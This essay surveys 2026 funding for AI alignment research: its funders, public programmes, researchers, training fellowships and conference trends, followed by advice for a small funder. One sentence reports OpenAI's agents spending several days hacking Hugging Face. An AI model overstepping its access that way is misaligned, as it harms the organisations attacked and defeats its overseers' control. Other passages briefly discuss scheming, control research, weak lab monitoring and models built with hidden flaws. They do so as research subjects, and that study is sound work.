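These funders gave about $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Much less than that goes to alignment research, because most of them also fund policy work, training or computer security, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. The totals exclude what the frontier labs spend on their own safety teams, and may count some money twice because a few of these funders give to one another.

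Coefficient Giving provided about 70 percent of total funding in 2025 and expects to provide about 55 percent in 2026. Relying less on one funder looks healthy, but the fall depends partly on money from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without that money, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be about 64 percent.

The money comes from even fewer people than these shares suggest. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. This year Moskovitz also supplied $29 million, nearly half, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons too. A researcher who applies to all three funders may therefore be asking the same two donors each time, though different people judge the applications.

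Coefficient Giving has tried to raise money from more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports directing more than $1 billion in total, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Both figures cover every cause Coefficient supports, not just alignment research.

Most of the largest new grants go to independent nonprofits. In 2026 Coefficient gave its biggest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organisation for theoretical alignment research and related experiments. About $52 million of this depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. When OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, the investigation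 needed someone from outside OpenAI, and Redwood's chief scientist helped carry it out.

Coefficient can also approve grants quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute, and Resolution waited six weeks. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

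### How much depends on AI companies

A fall in AI share prices could hurt most of these funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and the next large group of donors would be employees of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that this group would give $40 billion a year, but this depends on two companies selling shares to the public. That is more than twenty times what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026, so even a small part of it would greatly increase the field's funding.

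Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed its shares. Chen, who founded the grant platform Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI. He asked several people how likely the frontier labs were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One replied with an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude, and added that their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

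Nobody can know this probability with confidence, but 10 percent would be high enough to worry an organisation that had just doubled its staff. Another person who replied to Chen suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. That is partly right, since the work would be less urgent, but the models already in use would still need research. New Harvest faced the same funding problem in 2022, when its donors' investments and its own start-up shares fell together.

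Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company whose money supports them. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sometimes invest in AI companies, but by default they give the shares to a malaria charity to keep their AI policy funding independent of any financial interest. These rules help with conflicts of interest but don't protect grantees from a fall in their donors' wealth.

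### Public money that starts and stops

In 2023 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures persuaded the National Science Foundation to fund a programme with them called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Like the joint call in Paraná, the programme could have begun a handover from philanthropic to public funding.

The NSF and its partners gave $10.9 million to 11 university projects in the first round of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Most of the projects were about the safety of self-driving cars, robots or power systems, and only two, led from Harvard and UCLA, dealt mainly with generative AI. Professors at the other universities may have proposed work they were already doing, much as established biologists did when money for synthetic biology appeared. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the programme.

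Its nearest successor is AI Forge, which the NSF runs with DARPA. The programme covers interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate attacks, all close to the centre of alignment research. By August 2026, 129 institutions had signed up, but the programme had no active projects. It expects to invite proposals about every six months, and the deadline for the second round was 6 November.

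The terms suit established laboratories better than new ones. Each university can submit only one short proposal per round. First-round awards were worth up to $1.5 million, but awards last only 12 months, too short to support a doctoral student. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. The programme's stated purpose is national security, so its funding may depend on military needs. Still, the programme is the best evidence so far that an American agency wants this research for its own reasons.

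Britain's main effort has been the Alignment Project, which the government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the winners:

1. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. Staff assessed every one and shortlisted 101 for full proposals.
3. The shortlisted applicants worked with staff to improve their plans and budgets.
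4. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded.

The grant winners included economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford, who hold posts in subjects that don't depend on alignment money. Kenneth Warren took the same approach to tropical diseases, funding researchers who held posts in other subjects. The number of applications is weaker evidence of lasting interest, because the grants were worth up to £1 million.

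Only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million is public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, saying that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe for everyone. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt Sciences and several government bodies also contributed. Because reviewers stand between the companies and the researchers, this is probably a better way for researchers to take the labs' money than a direct grant.

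In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round of the project for that summer. Applications are now closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, now leads Resolution, and his new grant is worth more than four times the project's first round.

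Private programmes have been just as unsteady. The table shows their position at the start of November 2026, as Manifund reports it.

| Programme | Position |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Closed in August; a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Running; recommended 115 grants in its main 2026 round |
| Schmidt Sciences | All three AI safety calls of 2026 have closed, with no winners announced |
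| Future of Life Institute doctoral fellowship | Paused while the institute reconsiders it |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, started by AI companies | Apparently winding down |
| OpenAI Foundation | Preparing grants, but takes no applications for AI safety |

The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest to judge. In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He runs this part of its work, but the safety of AI models is only one of his four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and he did not say how he would divide the money.

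The Long-Term Future Fund closed partly because it had succeeded. Its managers said other funders now did the same work, and they themselves had more useful things to do. They also found it legally awkward to support individuals and for-profit companies through a charity. Small applicants can still get funding elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million in total, almost all in 2026. The fund closed after others had replaced it, which is a better exit than most in tropical disease research.

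### The researchers and where they work

By one rough count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions, up from 100. The count covers organisations, so it probably misses many professors and doctoral students who work on alignment in ordinary computer science departments. It also predates most of the growth that 2026 funding has paid for.

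There is no reliable breakdown of how many researchers work at universities, nonprofits, governments and frontier labs. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, though many of them test models for dangerous abilities instead of working on alignment. If the count of 600 technical safety researchers is about right, the institute is among the largest employers of such researchers outside the frontier labs.

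Nonprofits are growing quickly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, won more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is almost three times what the NSF programme gave its first 11 projects combined. Resolution says it pays well above the usual rate at universities and nonprofits, though less than the labs when the labs' shares are counted as pay. This lets it compete for people who would otherwise join a lab, but may also draw theorists away from university posts where they could have trained others.

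Money is no longer the main shortage at the larger funders. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own lack of staff is the main limit on its impact. EA Funds has based its new fund on the prediction that a great deal of money will soon arrive, before there are enough organisations to spend it.

### What happens to trainees

Many people want to enter the field. MATS received about 2,200 applications for around 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. By the time it advertised that programme, it had trained 446 fellows over four years, and it now runs three programmes a year.

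MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes and reports the same 80 percent. Its author gathered some of the data with AI tools and decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety, so the matching figure is weaker evidence than it appears.

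In the same research, about one fellow in nine went on to another fellowship. Doing so might be a sensible way to spend six months learning a new subject, or it might mean that some fellows can't find permanent jobs.

Some people worry that donors are paying to train staff for the frontier labs. The fellowship study estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at labs but not on their safety teams. Others work on those safety teams, which may well be useful, but they are no longer outside the labs. In a 2024 MATS survey of its early alumni, three said they were working on making AI more capable, two of them on training models at Anthropic.

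The labs also supply many of the teachers. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among its mentors' employers. Fellows learn from people with access to the best models and leave with references from possible employers. Without those mentors, MATS would have to shrink or rely on a much smaller group from universities and nonprofits.

None of this shows how much difference the training made. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. Many of them might have entered the field anyway, just as the best applicants in Manitoba probably would have won federal grants. About 600 applicants reached the last stage of MATS's selection process in 2026, and the roughly 480 who received no offer are a natural comparison group.

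### Alignment and mainstream machine learning

Critics complain that alignment research developed outside peer review. Researchers posted many of the early ideas on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where anyone with an account can comment or apply to do so, but no editor sends papers to hostile experts. Forum comments can be tougher than a journal review, and they come faster. But commenters usually accept the field's main assumptions already, and university hiring committees give little credit for forum posts.

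The complaint never applied to all alignment research. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper at what is now NeurIPS, one of the three main machine learning conferences, on training AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. The method became a standard way to train chatbots.

Defenders reply that alignment topics are now common at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. One group used a language model to classify every paper accepted at those conferences since 2019 from its title and abstract.

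| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The growth is very large, even allowing for some errors by the language model. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder. Without those 150, about 84 percent of them would remain, so by that measure the broad subject of AI safety no longer depends on its founding donors.

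But these figures cover a much broader field than the one those donors set out to build. Of the 2,328 papers across all years, 657 are about interpretability and another 783 are about resistance to attacks, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and safeguards. Many of these papers would interest any company that sells a chatbot. Only 34 of the 2,328 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, the subject Redwood did most to develop.

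Papers on these narrower topics often appear at workshops, as preprints or on the forums, so the conference count misses many of them. Even so, a young professor who wants to study scheming can't yet point to a large body of work at the conferences her colleagues respect. Mainstream researchers have mostly adopted the parts of alignment that resemble what they already did. This is very different from the treatment of cryonics, and it means that many researchers already work on related problems and might be persuaded to take up the narrower topics too.

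### Courses, posts and a second generation

Alignment research passed the first marker, repeated meetings, years ago, and courses have followed. In autumn 2025, for example, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety. The field also has a university-level textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks. But these courses are generally optional, so a computer science student can easily graduate without studying alignment. Many newcomers learn the subject from BlueDot or MATS, which can't award degrees.

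On paper, alignment research has fairly strong support from independent funders. The British, Canadian and Australian governments have all supported the Alignment Project, and two American agencies are behind AI Forge. But one of these programmes has no similar round planned this year, and the other had not started any projects by August. Cultivated meat receives public funding from more agencies than alignment research does, even though its total funding has collapsed.

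The field doesn't clearly have a dedicated review panel either. The Alignment Project's reviewers came closest, but they have judged only one round. Private funders use their own judges. Lightcone Commons names 15, nearly all well known in the AI safety community. They understand the subject better than a general NSF panel would, but the community is so small that they will often judge friends and former colleagues. A reader pointed this out when the Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to send most of their remaining money through Lightcone.

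Permanent posts are harder to count, because a university may hire someone in machine learning who then chooses to work on alignment. The best-known people to have done this include Russell and his former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who became a professor at MIT. Machine learning posts are more secure than posts in alignment alone, since the university will need someone to teach machine learning. But their holders can stop working on alignment without changing jobs.

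Hadfield-Menell is part of a second generation whose other members tend to work outside universities. Of two other students from Russell's centre, Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI and Rohin Shah went to Google DeepMind to work on safety. MATS alumni who lead groups have also mostly founded nonprofits and companies. These leaders can hire, mentor and publish, so the field is clearly training new researchers. But a nonprofit's director has to keep raising money to employ anyone, and students who want a doctorate must find a university supervisor. The number of professors may therefore limit how many fully trained researchers the new money can hire.

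## What a small funder of alignment research can do

A small funder can help with the shortage of professors, even though other donors now spend hundreds of times as much. Most of the largest new grants go to independent nonprofits, so a foundation that spends two or three million dollars a year could still make a big difference at universities, as the Sloan Foundation did in research on the risks of synthetic biology.

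Most of the older tactics carry over to alignment research, but nearly all of them need some changes.

| Task | What to copy | What must change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subject | Weaver's tests of readiness | Apply them to narrow topics, and ask whether outsiders can do the work without a lab's models | Moderate, mostly from one programme |
| Bringing in laboratories | A network of established groups | Recruit from machine learning, security and statistics | Fairly good |
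| Paying students | Grants tied to a willing supervisor | Expect frontier labs to hire many of the graduates | Moderate |
| Building tools | A few well-tested tools | Test them again on each generation of models | Good on past failures, weak on the remedy |
| Dealing with neighbours | Work on problems they already care about | Worry less about hostility and more about the subject drifting | Weak |
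| Winning posts | Retraining professors who already have them | Pay more for their time | Good for law, untested in machine learning |
| Finding public money | Paying for early results and large applications | Cover the gaps between short public awards | Moderate |
| Leaving | Announcing the end early | Review the plan every year | Moderate, mostly from one foundation |
| Measuring | Following rejected applicants | Report after one and three years as well as ten | Strong |

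Alignment is too broad a subject for a small funder. Another interpretability grant adds little, because hundreds of papers on interpretability and related topics already appear each year and companies want the results. Control and scheming (a model hiding its aims from the people who oversee it) are much more neglected. But some topics may be neglected because they are hard to study without a lab's models, so it makes sense to start by paying a professor for a short pilot project.

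Recruiting professors to alignment should be easier than recruiting them to mosquito research was. A computer security researcher who moves into alignment can keep using familiar methods and doesn't need a supply of insects. Henry Manne's summer school is probably the cheapest model to copy, and professors can publish quickly in machine learning, as they could in law. Paying 20 professors $8,000 each, roughly what Manne paid in today's money, plus $4,000 each for travel and lodging, would cost $240,000. If four of them went on to supervise students in the subject, that would be $60,000 per new supervisor.

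The funder could pay for a shared tool, such as a collection of openly available models that researchers have deliberately trained to have hidden flaws. Students could practise finding the flaws, and every group could compare its methods on the same models. The BioBricks catalogue suggests that ten carefully documented models would be more useful than a thousand unchecked ones.

Other tools are too expensive for a small funder. Suppose a new test for AI systems has 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and two experts attempt each task to measure its difficulty. Their work would take 3,200 hours and cost $960,000 at $300 an hour, before anyone has tested a model.

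### The vector network at 2026 prices

MacArthur's vector network cost $1.2 million a year, or $150,000 for each of its eight laboratories. The Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central bank, puts the consumer price index at 152.4 in 1995, the middle of the network's life, and at 321.9 in 2025. Prices then rose 3.4 percent in the year to August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The conversion is therefore:

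- Estimated index for 2026: 321.9 × 1.034 = 332.8
- Rise since 1995: 332.8 ÷ 152.4 = 2.18
- The whole network: $1.2 million × 2.18 = about $2.6 million a year
- Each laboratory: $150,000 × 2.18 = about $330,000 a year

The budget below would support eight university groups for the same amount. The prices are rough assumptions for the United States.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
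| Doctoral students | Two per group, at $100,000 each including fees and overheads | $1,600,000 |
| Computing | $60,000 per group | $480,000 |
| Three network meetings | 25 people at $1,500 each per meeting | $112,500 |
| One technical workshop | 35 people at $2,000 each | $70,000 |
| A two-week course | 35 students and 25 teachers, at $3,500 each | $210,000 |
| One administrator | Salary and benefits | $150,000 |
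| Total | | $2,622,500 |

The universities would still pay the professors. A modern funder might also find partners to share the cost of the course, as MacArthur did, according to Beaty and colleagues.

At $2.50 an hour per chip, a $60,000 computing budget rents almost three chips for a full year. That is enough for many experiments on small open models, but not for training a model close to the frontier.

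Starting all 16 students at once would be a mistake. A five-year doctorate costs $500,000 at these prices, so a funder setting aside the full cost in advance would need $8 million, about three years of its budget. It could instead start three students a year for $1.5 million annually, but the network would take five years to fill.

Paying for the last two years of doctorates already under way would be faster. Fully funding eight new students a year would cost $1.6 million, and the network would have its 16 students in the second year. The students would already know how to do research, and a supervisor would risk only the end of a project. New Harvest's dissertation award used the same idea on a much smaller scale.

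### When the labs hire the graduates

A frontier lab might pay an experienced researcher $1 million a year in salary and shares. For the same amount, the funder could support ten doctoral students for a year, or cover the students and computing of nearly four of its eight groups. At that pay, its entire budget would hire two people.

A funder of alignment research should expect to lose many of the researchers it trains to AI companies. The vector network never faced this problem, because no rich industry was competing for people who could alter mosquitoes.

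Suppose eight students finish each year, of whom five join labs, two join nonprofits and one becomes a professor. Even at only one a year, there would be ten new professors after ten years, each able to train more students. The supervisors would also still be there, so the funder should choose them more carefully than the students. It should ask for code and data to be public so that another student can continue the work when someone leaves.

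Asking students about their plans is gentler than forbidding grantees from joining a lab for a few years, and probably nearly as effective. Some donors may want such a ban, but it would put off some of the best applicants and be hard to enforce. A graduate who joins a lab's safety team may also do useful work there, though the funder shouldn't count that person as part of the field outside the labs.

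### What outsiders can't see

A professor can study a published model, but much of the best evidence about frontier AI is private. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

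People who had read Anthropic's internal version of the report thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed, because that version included examples missing from the public one. A university group with only the public report could not have corrected that guess.

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

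A few outsiders now have much better access to AI companies' internal models and tools. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and the raw text those models write as they reason. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

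Anthropic used that kind of power the following month. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, but a doctoral student can't build a career on a thesis whose main evidence is secret.

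A small funder should therefore choose questions that outsiders can answer with open models, mathematics or careful reading. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the problem was a staff survey in which Anthropic asked too few people, framed the questions badly and counted one missing answer as a "no". Finding such faults takes careful reading and depends more on statistical skill than on having a powerful model.

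The funder could also ask whether a nonprofit with access would host a professor for a term. The professor might return with a better idea of which questions matter, even if much of what they saw had to stay private.

### Students who graduate into a different world

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

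At that rate, a three-year fellowship that started today would span ten doublings. By its end, models could do tasks that take a person about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. Such a long extrapolation is too uncertain to plan on, but even five doublings would greatly change what a new graduate is useful for. The vector network, by comparison, took nine years to get from its first list of goals to a genetically altered mosquito.

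Some forecasters think very little time is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than he did, but he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

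Models have improved less at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment researchers need both skills, and a good doctorate teaches them. This evidence suggests it is still worth training people, though models could catch up before a student who starts in 2027 graduates.

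AI may also let small groups compete with larger nonprofits. If AI agents write most of the code, two students might run experiments that used to need a team of six. The funder should then spend more on computing. Supporting one student in a group instead of two would raise the group's computing budget from $60,000 to $160,000.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by the AI model Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The review may be thoughtful, but readers can't simply trust a model to judge whether models like it are safe. Somebody still has to check this kind of work, and that is a good subject for a university group.

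The best response to fast progress is to commit to people for longer than to projects. For example, the funder could guarantee a student's income until graduation but let them change topic every six months. The MacArthur Foundation gave its laboratories similar freedom because scientists were the best judges of what to try next.

### Universities, nonprofits, labs or quick results

Universities are worth funding mainly because they keep training people after the donor has left. A professor whose salary doesn't depend on the AI industry can criticise a lab without much risk to their job, and one required course could introduce alignment to hundreds of students who had never considered it. Universities have also been the most neglected, so a small grant should make more difference there. The main drawback is that almost everything they do takes years.

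Independent nonprofits are faster than universities and can concentrate on one problem. METR could send six employees to work in Anthropic's offices, which would be hard for a professor with classes to teach. A nonprofit can also work on a topic that no university department would hire for. But established nonprofits have donors who give tens of millions of dollars, so a small funder would do more good by helping a new group through its first year, or by paying for work that might annoy those donors.

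A small donor who funds the training and placement of people in AI labs would often be paying for something that would have happened anyway, because labs can easily afford to train their own staff. Placement does have advantages. It would be cheap, because the lab would pay the salary, and it gives people the best models, the most computing and a chance to influence decisions directly. If a lab adopts a better safeguard, it can protect millions of users within weeks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and has far more influence if it is at the frontier (printed in full in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

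Buying results makes the most sense if AI will soon do most research. A long-lasting field is of little use if the important decisions come in the next three years. The funder could offer $200,000 for a reliable way to detect one particular kind of deception, and pay whoever produced it. But it is hard to specify in advance what a good result would look like. A method that works on today's models may also fail on next year's, and nobody would be employed to maintain it.

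Universities are probably the best main choice for most small funders, because few large donors are competing to fund them. Supporting students near the end of their doctorates also produces some results within two years. A funder confident that AI will automate most alignment research by 2029 should mostly buy results instead. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed tests useful, that would be a good reason to shift toward buying results.

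### Could growth make the field worse?

Some researchers worry that rapid growth will fill alignment with weak work, that experienced people will spend their time reviewing poor papers, and that newcomers might relabel whatever they were already doing. Synthetic biology attracted plenty of relabelled work and still became a stable field, so relabelling doesn't necessarily ruin a field. But synthetic biologists could eventually see whether an engineered cell worked, while a poor test of a model's honesty can look convincing for years. The simplest protection is to leave money unspent when there aren't enough good applicants.

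The field may end up serving the companies it studies. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and a friendly outside review may help a company avoid regulation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

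METR's record partly answers Gyges. METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. People merely protecting a friend probably wouldn't have written that. But METR has agreed each time that the overall risk was low, and outsiders can't fully check whether it was right.

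Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic, and more research grants won't change that. A small funder can at least pay for critics who have no ties to the labs and refuse any agreement that lets a company veto its grantees' publications. Its grantees would lose some access, but other groups already have access under such agreements.

### Signs of a stall

Alignment research could stall even as its total funding rises, for example if most of the new money goes to existing organisations. A funder can check for this every year with a few simple counts.

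| What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Professors supervising at least one alignment doctorate | No increase for two years |
| Graduates' first jobs | Nobody takes a university post for three years |
| Grants from agencies that did not help to start the field | A public programme ends and no other replaces it |
| The groups' income without the funder's own grants | Less than half remains |
| First-time speakers at the main workshops | Fewer than one in five |
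| Conference papers on control and scheming | No growth while interpretability keeps growing |
| Outside groups using the shared tools | Only the funder's grantees use them |
| What companies let outsiders study and publish | More redactions, or fewer outsiders with access |

The thresholds are guesses, and a funder should choose its own before it sees the first year's figures. It should also ask people who leave why they left. One bad year means little, especially with only eight groups. If several counts are poor for two years in a row, the funder should stop adding students and find out what is wrong. If there are too few supervisors, it may need another summer school. If there are plenty but the graduates can't find university posts, the next grant should go towards a new professor's start-up costs.
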